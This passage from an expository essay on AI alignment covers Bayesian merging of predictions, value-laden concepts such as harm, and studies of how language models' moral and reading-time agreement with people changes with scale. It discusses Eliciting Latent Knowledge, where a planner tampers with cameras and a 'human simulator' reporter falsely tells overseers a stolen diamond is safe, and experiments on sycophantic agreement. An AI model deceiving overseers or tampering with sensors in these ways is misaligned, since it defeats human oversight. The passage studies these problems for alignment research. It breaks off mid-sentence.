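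Wyeth and colleagues doubt that the solution describes people. It requires all players to use the same reflective oracle, so that they resolve circular predictions in the same way. They find this hard to justify, though they speculate that members of a common culture might come close. The solution also gives every player a prior that covers the whole set of strategies. A human with narrower beliefs than the learner's may assign zero probability to the learner's actual strategy, in which case Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply.

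## Value-laden concepts and what shared predictions leave open

The human and the learner could forecast people's verdicts as well as coin tosses, signals and moves in games. For example, they could forecast whether a patient will call a treatment harmful or a worker will call a pay scale unfair. The merging results apply to verdicts as to any other observations. But someone who wants a learner to understand harm usually wants it to do more than predict when people will use the word.

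### Concepts that depend on what matters to people

A value-laden concept is one whose boundary depends on what matters to people. In the entry *value laden* on the website Arbital, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the term to any category that an agent couldn't reliably identify without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. Suppose an AI has to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5 percent rise in a thyroid hormone probably isn't important, but most people would say that a 5 percent rise in serotonin is important if it changes the patient's emotional state. The AI could learn from biology alone that both levels will rise, but not which rise matters.

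In 1985 Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. Calling an act brutal, for example, describes what happened and also condemns it. John McDowell had argued in 1981 that an outsider who saw no point in a community's evaluations might be unable to work out how its members would apply such a word to new cases, because the things it covers may have nothing in common that can be described in neutral terms. Williams thought that an observer could follow a community's use of a thick concept by imagining the community's point of view, without sharing its values.

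A concept is response-dependent if whether it applies to something depends on how suitable people would respond in suitable conditions. On a common account, a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal light. "Funny" and "nauseating" are other standard examples. Red is not value-laden, since nobody's goals affect which things look red. If harm is response-dependent as well as value-laden, which things are harmful depends on whose responses count as suitable and how much those people know.

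Even if McDowell's argument is right, a learner can use examples to forecast how people will apply a thick concept, though with a greater total loss. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could reproduce a community's verdicts about brutality, although no short neutral definition exists. By the bound in the previous section, not knowing that program at the start would add at most about 10,000 bits to a universal learner's total loss, or a hundredth of a bit per verdict over a million verdicts.

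### Predicting, applying and caring

A learner could agree with people about harm by predicting what they will call harmful, by applying the word as they do to cases nobody has judged, or by caring about harm as they do. It can do one of these without the others. A poisoner, for example, may know as well as any doctor which substances people call harmful, and may be better at classifying new ones, without sharing the doctor's concern about harm.

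We need to distinguish H from J to see which of these merging guarantees. H is what the human believes about the world, including what the human expects to say in future. J is the judgment process that produces the human's verdicts, including the human's habits and mistakes. Suppose a person reads accident reports and calls borderline cases harmful 70 percent of the time just after reading about a gruesome injury and 50 percent of the time otherwise. The person doesn't know this and expects to say "harmful" 60 percent of the time in both situations. A learner whose prior allows for such effects will settle on 70 and 50 percent, so its forecasts merge with J and not with H. If the two situations are equally common, the learner will predict the verdicts better than the person does, by about 30 bits per thousand verdicts.

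In general, J and the process that selects the cases together define a probability measure over streams that alternate between cases and the human's verdicts on them. If the learner's prior dominates that measure, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies with J in place of H, and the learner's forecasts of the whole stream merge with J's probabilities. Because J actually produces the verdicts, this result describes what will happen, not only what someone expects.

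The learner will also learn to predict verdicts that it thinks are mistaken. Suppose the human and the learner read the same medical records about a bread preservative. The human's prior rules out slow liver damage from small doses, but the learner's doesn't. The learner becomes 95 percent sure that the preservative damages the liver and 98 percent sure that the human will call it harmless. Further verdicts of "harmless" will improve the learner's predictions of the human's verdicts but needn't change its opinion about whether the preservative damages the liver.

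Merging helps much less with cases that nobody has judged. If the learner and J both give a kind of case a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever coming up, they can forecast opposite verdicts on it while d_n is only 0.001. Arbital's example is a cryonically suspended brain, one frozen in the hope of later revival. Suppose programmers teach an AI the concept of a person without including such a brain in the training data. By many simple measures, the brain is more like a rock than a living human, and the simplest category that fits the training data probably leaves it out. The programmers might still want the AI to treat it as a person until proven otherwise, for reasons that didn't matter in any training case.

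Merging also gives the learner no reason to care about harm. This account of learning covers only probabilities, and a learner could have the same probabilities while preferring more harm, less harm or neither. As the Arbital entry points out, an AI could know exactly what a poison does to the body, but it would need a preference about what happens in order to not want to give the poison to someone.

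### Two meanings that fit every verdict

Merging also leaves open what the human's verdicts are about. Consider two hypotheses about the meaning of "harmful". On the *current* reading, a thing is harmful if people now say it is. On the *informed* reading, it is harmful if they would say so knowing the relevant facts. A learner can combine either reading with the same model of J, and then both give every possible record of verdicts the same probability. After any record x,

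odds(current : informed | x) = (9/1) · P(x | current)/P(x | informed) = 9/1,

if the learner began with odds of 9 to 1. The odds will still be 9 to 1 after a million verdicts.

These odds affect how the learner applies the word. In the table, the learner is 95 percent sure that informed people would call the preservative harmful. It also considers a spice that most people wrongly fear.

| Case | Chance that people now call it harmful | Chance that informed people would | Probability of harm at 9 to 1 for the current reading | Probability of harm at 9 to 1 for the informed reading |
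|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken arm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Preservative | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Feared spice | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

Two learners with these opposite priors make identical forecasts of every verdict, so the total variation distance between their forecasts is always zero. Yet their probabilities that the preservative is harmful still differ by 0.74. This resembles the permanent disagreement about an unobserved state in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, except that these learners interpret the evidence about the world in the same way and differ only about what a word refers to.

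Informing people and asking them again may not help the learner decide between the two readings. Suppose a thousand people learn about the liver damage and 960 of them now call the preservative harmful. The learner becomes surer of what informed people say, but it expected that result on both readings, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 against the informed reading. If many of the thousand add that they had been wrong before, that needn't change the odds either, because "I was wrong" is another verdict that J produces, and both readings can predict it. The learner could have a prior on which people are four times as likely to retract a verdict if the informed reading is correct. Two independent retractions would then change the odds to 9 to 16. But the factor of four comes from the prior, and no record of verdicts could have supplied it.

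The informed reading is more plausible than the current one, because on the current reading the preservative becomes harmful when people find out about the damage, even though their livers were already failing. But this argument relies on a judgment about what "harmful" ought to mean. The informed reading also has many versions, depending on which facts people learn, in what order, and how long they have to think.

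*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes differences in people's judgments from differences in how they represent what they are judging. Its main example is Galileo and Pope Urban VIII, who disagreed about whether the Sun or the Earth was at the centre of the universe. Early Sun-centred and Earth-centred models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky, so a test based on those predictions would have suggested that the two men agreed. Some observations could separate the theories, notably the cycles of Venus. No observation can separate the two readings of "harmful" unless the learner already has a view about what would count as evidence of meaning.

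### Why behaviour does not fix values

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), argue that watching what people do, as well as what they say, isn't enough to find out what they care about, even for a learner that can already predict everything a person will do. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to recover both.

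Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Someone who eats the bread with the preservative every day might fit any of these descriptions:

- The person wants to be healthy, plans fairly well, and has a false belief about the bread.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner would produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function.
- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, for their own sake, and plans perfectly.
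- The person wants the opposite of what the first description says and systematically plans to fail.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring the simplest description, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. A short program can construct the second and third descriptions from the behaviour itself, so neither is much longer than the shortest possible description. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner takes only a short instruction, so the fourth is about as simple as the first. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible description is more complex than the second and third, because it has to specify each of the person's biases and how strong it is. For instance, it must include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

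Suppose the shortest sensible description takes 1,100 bits and the one that includes no wants takes 1,020. Under a universal prior, the second is then 2^80, or about a trillion trillion, times more likely. Both predict the same behaviour, so observation never changes those odds. The practical losses can be large too. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

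Like the universal prior, these results depend on the choice of programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Choosing a language that favours the sensible description would solve the problem only by assuming the answer.

People frequently judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as approximately rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would be sufficient, but they don't show how small that set could be. A learner could find out which assumptions people make, since these are facts about J, but it would need a further reason to adopt them. People's assessments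 of their own rationality can also shift with culture, argument and even the order of the questions.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes one such assumption: people value many things because they believe those things lead to others they value. This would let a learner predict values that nobody has ever expressed. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health. The same reasoning extends to catastrophes that have never happened.

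We can put numbers on de Font-Reaulx's example of someone who values smoking because of a false belief. Suppose the person gives the pleasure of smoking a value of 3 and a certain disease a value of −50, and believes that smoking doesn't affect the risk of the disease, so they value smoking at 3. If smoking actually raises the risk by 20 percentage points, its value with correct beliefs is 3 − 0.2 · 50 = −7. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should act on the value of 3 or the value of −7. Assuming that values have a rational structure lets the learner calculate both numbers, which is progress, but choosing between them is the same problem as choosing between the current and informed readings of "harmful". Whether the learner should defer to the smoker's decision is a separate question.

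### Reporting the truth or simulating a judge

A similar problem arises for plain facts when people train a model with answers they can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses it to find actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine while something terrible happens. The model may represent the tampering internally, and the problem is to train it to report what it represents.

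Suppose a camera is watching a diamond, and a second system, the reporter, uses the model's internal state to answer questions about the diamond. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to answer correctly. Two different kinds of reporter would give the same correct answers in training. One translates the model's representation of the diamond into an answer. The other, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the "human simulator", works out what a person would conclude from the camera images and gives that as its answer. If a thief later takes the diamond and hacks the camera, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator says that the diamond is safe.

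Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. Suppose people get 1 percent of the answers wrong, in ways that a model of human reasoning can predict. A translator that treats these mistakes as random noise needs about 0.08 more bits per answer than a simulator that predicts them. Even if the simulator itself takes 500 more bits to describe, its total becomes smaller than the translator's after about 6,200 answers. Removing all the mistakes only makes the two fit the answers equally well again. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that an AI trained on perfect answers still has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they believe.

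One could give simplicity more weight, so that a short rule with noise beats a long one that reproduces every mistake. If each bit of description counts double, the translator in this example scores better until about 12,400 answers. But the extra weight has to keep growing with the data, and it also penalizes real exceptions. Such a learner would take the frozen brain's status as a person to be another mistake in the labels.

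Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical camera images. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and faked the images. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so rewarding reporters during training when their answers differ would rule out a pure simulator. But a reporter could also earn the reward by changing its wording between the two worlds while still calling the diamond safe in both.

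*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" language models in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, recovered correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. This is evidence that language models represent facts that their answers get wrong, which is encouraging for questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Researchers can check such a probe because they know the correct answers to their test questions. To check a probe for harm in the same way, they would first have to choose between the current and informed readings of "harm".

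### Modelling what the evaluator believed

If the human's feedback depends on false beliefs, a learner could try to model those beliefs and correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew they believed the hand was grasping the ball could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

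In their model, the evaluator gives each feature of an AI's behaviour a weight. The behaviour's true value is found by multiplying the strength of each feature actually present by its weight and adding the results. The evaluator's score is calculated the same way, but from the features the evaluator believes are present. One of their examples uses four features of computer code: a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. Suppose the evaluator's weights for these are −5, −2, 1 and 3, and the learner knows the features but not the weights. If a code sample is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, the evaluator scores it 3, although it is worth −2 by the evaluator's own weights.

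Suppose scores on other samples have already fixed the last three weights. A learner that notices the vulnerability and treats the score of 3 as accounting for it will conclude that vulnerabilities have zero weight. If the learner also knows that the evaluator missed the vulnerability, it will instead conclude that this score contains no information about that weight, which could still be anything, even a large positive number. If the evaluator then notices a vulnerability in one more sample and scores that sample at −2, the weight must be −5, and the learner can correct the earlier score from 3 to −2.

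Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true values if and only if every permitted change to the weights that alters the value of some possible behaviour also changes at least one score. The evaluator therefore has to notice each relevant kind of problem at least sometimes, but doesn't need to understand everything. The learner also needs a good enough model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large AI model, perhaps by prompting the AI to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this proposal as preliminary, and it is unclear whether such a prompt would change the AI's internal representations or only its answers.

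Their method assumes the informed reading, since it applies the evaluator's weights to the features that are actually present. It is a good way to work out what that reading implies, but it can't give a reason to prefer that reading to the current one. No method can identify from scores alone which features the evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", can fit any combination of scores and true values, but specifying that model requires knowing the true values already.

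Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, label each training example with a description of who is judging it. After training, they ask the model to answer for a better evaluator than any it has seen. In one experiment, a language model learned to check one-digit sums from feedback that rewarded agreeing with the user. When the user's answer was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. After training with correct labels, a model asked to answer for a strict evaluator wrongly agreed 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent after training without labels. These are averages over nine runs, and in three of them the labels made little difference.

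Those evaluators were not consistently misleading, because a wrong answer earned less than 1 point for agreement whenever the evaluator's suggestibility was below 1. In a second experiment, the model learned only from politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased answers, it was even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent when trained without labels and 82 percent before this training. The labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost through slanted training. For harm, a label such as "an evaluator who knows all the facts" would help only if the model already connected it to the right verdicts.

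### Translating one model's concepts into another's

The human and the learner might make the same predictions but divide up the world differently, and the learner may then have nothing that corresponds to the human's concept of harm. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. They represent a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. In their setup, the two agents agree completely about the probabilities of two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables.

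Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

If one agent's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable the other agent uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. This is because a natural variable can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is information they share, and the other agent's variable must contain all the information they share. The guarantee holds only for natural variables. The other agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its explanation, so a variable that is always a function of the other agent's must be computable from either one alone.

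The theorem also holds approximately, and the running example comes close to satisfying its conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 tosses, either batch almost perfectly reveals which of the learner's nine rates is correct, and the batches are independent given the rate. Temperature is another example, since two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium reveal the same temperature and are otherwise almost unrelated.

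Liver damage from the preservative probably qualifies too. Two large groups of patients would reveal the same average effect, and given that effect, their results would be roughly independent. But suppose X₁ and X₂ are two large groups' verdicts on whether the preservative is harmful. Both groups reveal the prevailing opinion that it is harmless, and that opinion, including the mistakes they share, explains their agreement. The verdict people would give if informed isn't natural here, because neither group's verdicts reveal it. For verdicts, then, the variable that is sure to translate corresponds to the current reading.

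An exchange in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* makes a similar point about oak trees. If someone carves the same number into two oaks, we can exclude it from the concept of an oak by requiring that the concept still be learnable from a sample of oaks after several are left out. If someone carves it into enough oaks, it becomes part of what oaks have in common, and the requirement no longer excludes it. Similarly, such a requirement would not exclude a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

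Natural latent variables also don't always exist. The same exchange includes the point that an agent could make its predictions from a huge precomputed table that contains no variable explaining how distant parts of a gas are connected. None of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is value-laden, and their theorem gives no reason to expect a natural variable for harm as a whole. The theorem could establish shared terms for injuries, pains and losses, which people could then use to try to define harm. They would still need another way to decide how much each of these matters, and to whom.

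### Separating facts from statements

Much of what people write is false, and a model trained to predict text learns to repeat it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting the training data so that each claim comes with its source. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true. The model then treats the truth of the original claim as a latent variable, which it infers from all the evidence. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained this way would learn more about the people making the claims without having to believe them. The work is under way at LawZero, the authors' AI safety organisation.

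This approach addresses the confusion between H or J and the facts. In the preservative example, the learner would read "the human said that the preservative is harmless" and could still conclude that the preservative damages the liver, because the learner has plenty of evidence besides opinions, such as blood tests and death rates. Rewriting the data doesn't supply comparable evidence about the meaning of "harmful". Both readings of the word are consistent with the human having made that statement, so the odds remain at 9 to 1.

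Fornasiere and colleagues intend their system to average over theories that fit the evidence equally well, rather than seek out experiments that might separate them. That is reasonable for two theories of physics, because a scientist can run the experiment later. For the two readings of "harmful", the average depends permanently on the prior. One use they propose for the system is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will harm humans. Suppose it blocks any action when that probability is above one half. It would allow the preservative if the prior odds were 9 to 1 for the current reading, and block it if they were 9 to 1 for the informed reading.

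Users would question the system in a "fact mode", the form used only for known information in the rewritten data. "The preservative damaged her liver" could appear in that form once the medical evidence was good enough. "The preservative harmed her" could appear there only if someone decided which sentences about harm count as known, and that decision would be a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong describe.

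## How agreement with people changes as language models improve

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text. Researchers have measured whether they become more or less like people as they improve. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not strictly apply to them, because training adjusts a network's internal numbers, its parameters, to improve its predictions rather than conditioning exactly on a prior. Models and people also see different data. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on as many as 15 trillion words, 150,000 times that number.

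A language model is trained to predict what people write, so as it improves, its predictions should more closely match how people actually write. Training doesn't reward it for matching what a reader expects to come next, and readers predict text imperfectly.

### Predicting the next word

A word's surprisal is the model's log loss on that word. If the model gave the word a probability of 1/8, the word's surprisal is 3 bits. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists can compare a model's surprisals with reading times. They measure these times by tracking how long a reader's eyes rest on each word, or by showing a text one word at a time and recording how soon the reader presses a key for the next.

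Among small models, those that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse among larger ones. They tested 17 models from three families, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories and ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler predicted each reading time from simple features such as the word's length, then measured how much adding a model's surprisals improved the prediction. In every family and on both sets of texts, the smallest model's surprisals helped most, and larger models predicted the text better but the reading times worse. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons.

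Much of the mismatch with human reading times came from nouns and adjectives, especially names. The largest models typically gave these words at least four times the probability that the smallest did, and so underestimated how long people would take to read them. A model can easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis", but people still take longer to read names than ordinary nouns. These models weren't trained on human approval, so the divergence came from learning to predict text.

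Later studies tried to explain the result. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) traced it mainly to rare words, which larger models predict too accurately. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fit best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, after which the fit worsens. Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch to memory, since models retain far more of what they have read than people do and have near-perfect access to the earlier words of the text in front of them. Restricting that access usually improves the fit, though they call the evidence preliminary.

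A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the earlier studies took predictions only from the last one. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) partly corrected those studies' findings in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* by also taking predictions from the inner layers of 21 models. When they used each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted the human data at least as well as smaller ones. For one set of stories, predictions from the second fifth of the layers improved the fit to reading times more than three times as much as those from the last fifth.

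Choosing the best of up to 64 layers favours deep models, but this can't fully explain the result, because in the larger models typically about 80 percent of inner layers beat the previous best score from a last layer. However, smaller models still did better on one task where people choose between two possible next words, and in several languages other than English. The models' output comes from the last layer, so a large model's output can be less human-like than the predictions from its inner layers.

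Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that reading times follow simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. They tracked ten models through training and compared them with the reading times of 470 people. In almost every case, the fit peaked when a model's surprisals most resembled those statistics. This may be because the eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully processed the preceding words. In Kuribayashi and colleagues' results, too, the early layers that fitted reading times best were also closest to two-word statistics. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports a follow-up by Kuribayashi's group in which early layers fitted ordinary reading and later layers fitted the difficulty of awkward sentences. *A Systematic Analysis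 of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), which concerns Chinese, raises the possibility that the effect of model size also varies with genre.

Reading times therefore reflect quick habits as well as expectations, so a worse fit to them is only weak evidence that a model's predictions have diverged from a reader's. Tests that ask people to predict words measure expectations more directly, and they show a gap. Oh and Linzen cite an experiment with texts that repeat an earlier passage. Models gave the repeated words probabilities near one, while people predicted them less accurately.

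### Choosing whom to save

The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) put similar dilemmas to 52 models. Each model chose between two outcomes itself, rather than predicting what people would choose. In the terms of the previous section, this tests whether a model applies moral considerations as people do.

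The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated its effect, which is how much it changed the probability of being saved. In people's choices, being human rather than a pet raises that probability by about 0.6, and being young rather than old raises it by about 0.5. The distance between a model and people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their nine effects. If a model matched people on seven factors but had effects of 0.9 instead of 0.6 on the other two, its distance would be 0.42.

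A model that chose at random would have nine effects of zero and a distance of roughly 1.1, and several real models had larger distances than that.

| Model | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | about 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.8 |
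| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 to 1.0 |

Among the models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance from people for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.8 to 1.6 in one update, and GPT-4o was further from people than GPT-4. Many models shared people's preferences but exaggerated them. GPT-4's effects for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets were above 0.9, so it almost always chose those options where people are divided.

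Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, though some of those sizes are estimates. The distance from people's judgments fell by about 21 percent for each tenfold increase in size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially among the smaller models. Newer models were not detectably closer once Takemoto controlled for size.

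### A split between measures

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate, from 0 to 4, how wrong the acts were in 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. In one scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing roughly as people did. But for almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. They treated disloyalty and disobedience as less serious than people did, and cruelty and unfairness as more serious.

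Kirgis's study also tests how models apply moral concepts, but it differs from Takemoto's in several ways that could explain the conflicting trends. The Moral Machine asks for life-and-death choices, while Kirgis asked for ratings of mostly everyday misconduct, including disloyalty, which American liberals and conservatives judge differently. The Moral Machine's human baseline comes from internet users worldwide, and Kirgis's comes from a US sample. Takemoto also included very small models, some of which barely track human preferences, while Kirgis tested mainly large commercial ones. Agreement could rise as models become competent and then fall as they develop a distinctive outlook. GPT-4o's ratings were further from people's than GPT-4's, which fits that pattern, but nobody has tested it across both kinds of question. Kirgis calls the study's results preliminary because the samples of questions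 and answers are small.

Both human baselines are also older than nearly all the models, so neither study could detect people's own views shifting towards a model's.

### Learning from text and training on approval

A model can come to agree with people by learning their judgments from text or because its developers reward it for answers that people approve of. These rewards are part of post-training, which turns a "base" model that only predicts text into an assistant. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare a base model with its post-trained version, which neither Moral Machine study does. Takemoto preferred post-trained models because base models often give unusable answers, and Kirgis says that researchers can't tell from the ratings which stage of training caused the drift.

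In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested language models on psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They gave each model the transcript of a person's session and measured its log loss on what the person did next. The experiments cover human behaviour in general, and moral judgment is a small part of them. Within the Qwen family, base models predicted people better with each generation. Post-training made the predictions worse in nearly every comparison, and this effect grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effects are small but consistent across model families. The post-trained models' most probable answers also matched people's less often, so greater certainty doesn't fully explain the worse predictions.

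Base models have therefore become better at predicting people's responses and, in their final outputs, worse at fitting reading times. Both results can hold because the text being predicted differs. In the psychology transcripts it is the person's response, so a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at predicting people. In the reading studies it is the author's next word, and a model that predicts that word better than a reader can will fit the reader's times worse.

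In *SimBench*, by contrast, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that above about 10 billion parameters, post-trained models predicted people's answers better than their base versions did. They asked 45 models how groups of people would answer questions from 20 datasets, and scored the forecasts by total variation distance. A score of 0 is no better than treating all answers as equally likely, and 100 is perfect. If 80 percent of people choose one of two options, a forecast of 62 percent scores about 40. The best model averaged 40.8. Scores rose with model size, and were lower on Moral Machine dilemmas than on opinion surveys. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13 before post-training and 28 after it, yet its base version was the best predictor in Binz and colleagues' tests.

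Differences in how the studies got answers from the models probably explain much of this. Hu and colleagues took base models' forecasts from the probabilities the models gave to each answer, but asked post-trained models to write down percentages. Binz and colleagues used the probability each model gave to the actual response, for both base and post-trained models. Post-training may make a model better at predicting people's judgments while making its own responses less like theirs, and a single score for "agreement" would not separate these two effects.

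Across 13 pairs of models, Hu and colleagues also found that post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, but lowered them where opinion was most divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, but it reports a similar pattern in moral advice about real dilemmas. Models matched people's verdicts where there was consensus but failed to capture the range of views where there wasn't. Contested questions have no single human judgment process for a model to approach, and a model that always gives the majority's answer misrepresents people who disagree.

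Text alone probably teaches models some moral distinctions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that recovered categories such as care and loyalty from models' internal activity, which suggests that these categories can form without explicit moral training. But a model that has learned how people judge may still answer differently. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions about reporting someone's misconduct: what is right, what people would do, and what the model decides. Models' predictions of what people would do matched human answers well overall. The gap between models' answers about what people should do and what people would do varied with model size and the kind of post-training. However, the comparison was between two post-trained versions, so it can't isolate what the models learned from text.

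Some aspects of moral judgment don't appear to change with capability. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether misleading pressure could move nine models away from answers labelled correct. More capable models resisted better on factual questions, where the correlation between capability and susceptibility was −0.78, but on moral questions the correlation was 0.03. With only nine models, the study could have missed a moderate trend, and a comparison of finished models can't show which stage of training is responsible for the results.

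*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted the reasons models give into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Most adults reason at stage 4, which appeals to law and social order. Models of every size mostly gave reasons from stages 5 and 6, which appeal to rights and universal principles. The study measured only the models' explanations, not their predictions or choices, and it can't separate the effects of learning from those of approval training either. Some models gave these high-stage reasons for choices that belonged to a lower stage, so a model's stated principles are a poor guide to what it will choose.

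## Agreement when the learner selects and acts

Language models write text as well as predict it, and people have to decide how far to trust what they write. David Johnston has proposed that merging could help. He worries that people will hand a task to an AI because the likely results look good to them, when a better forecaster would have advised against it. If the AI's probabilities had merged with theirs, their forecast of its output would be about right.

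### Text that seems right

Johnston assumes that a text's consequences depend only on its words, whoever or whatever wrote them, and that the generator writes by sampling from its own predictive distribution. If that distribution has merged with the person's, the person can forecast the generator's texts just as well as any others.

Suppose half the texts a person reads are true, and the person misjudges 1 percent of the true ones and 1 percent of the false ones. Then 99 percent of the texts that seem true to the person are true. The same is true of the generator's output if it draws texts from the same distribution. If the person instead misjudges 30 percent of the generator's false texts, the figure drops to 77 percent.

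Merging requires compatible priors, which are hard to arrange. Johnston compares an infant's brain with an untrained network, since both start with broad guesses about what text might be meaningful and then refine them. It might be enough for the two priors to agree about what is possible, but nobody knows how closely a network would have to resemble a brain for that to happen. Models already predict the next word much better than people do, so Johnston accepts that the full distributions haven't merged.

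The person and the generator may still agree about a few simple features of a text. For example, the features "seems right to me" and "is true" have four combinations, so three numbers describe how often a generator produces each. A person's prior can easily cover every possible value of those numbers, even if the generator's beliefs about text are much richer. The person can also learn the numbers from examples. Someone who checks 1,000 of the generator's texts that seem right and finds that 990 are true can estimate the share of such texts that are true to within about 0.6 percentage points.

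Somebody has to check the examples, and Johnston concedes that a classifier trained on enough checked examples might work better than the person's impressions. Those impressions would still matter for things nobody thought to check. For example, a person might not bother to penalise text that does them psychological harm, because such text seems unlikely. Johnston also admits that the argument covers only simple features. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so twenty features give more than a million.

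### How selection breaks the guarantee

People often ask for many texts and keep the best. Suppose H and L have come to differ by at most ε on every event. Let B be the event that a text is good enough to keep, and let A be any other event, such as the text being true. Then

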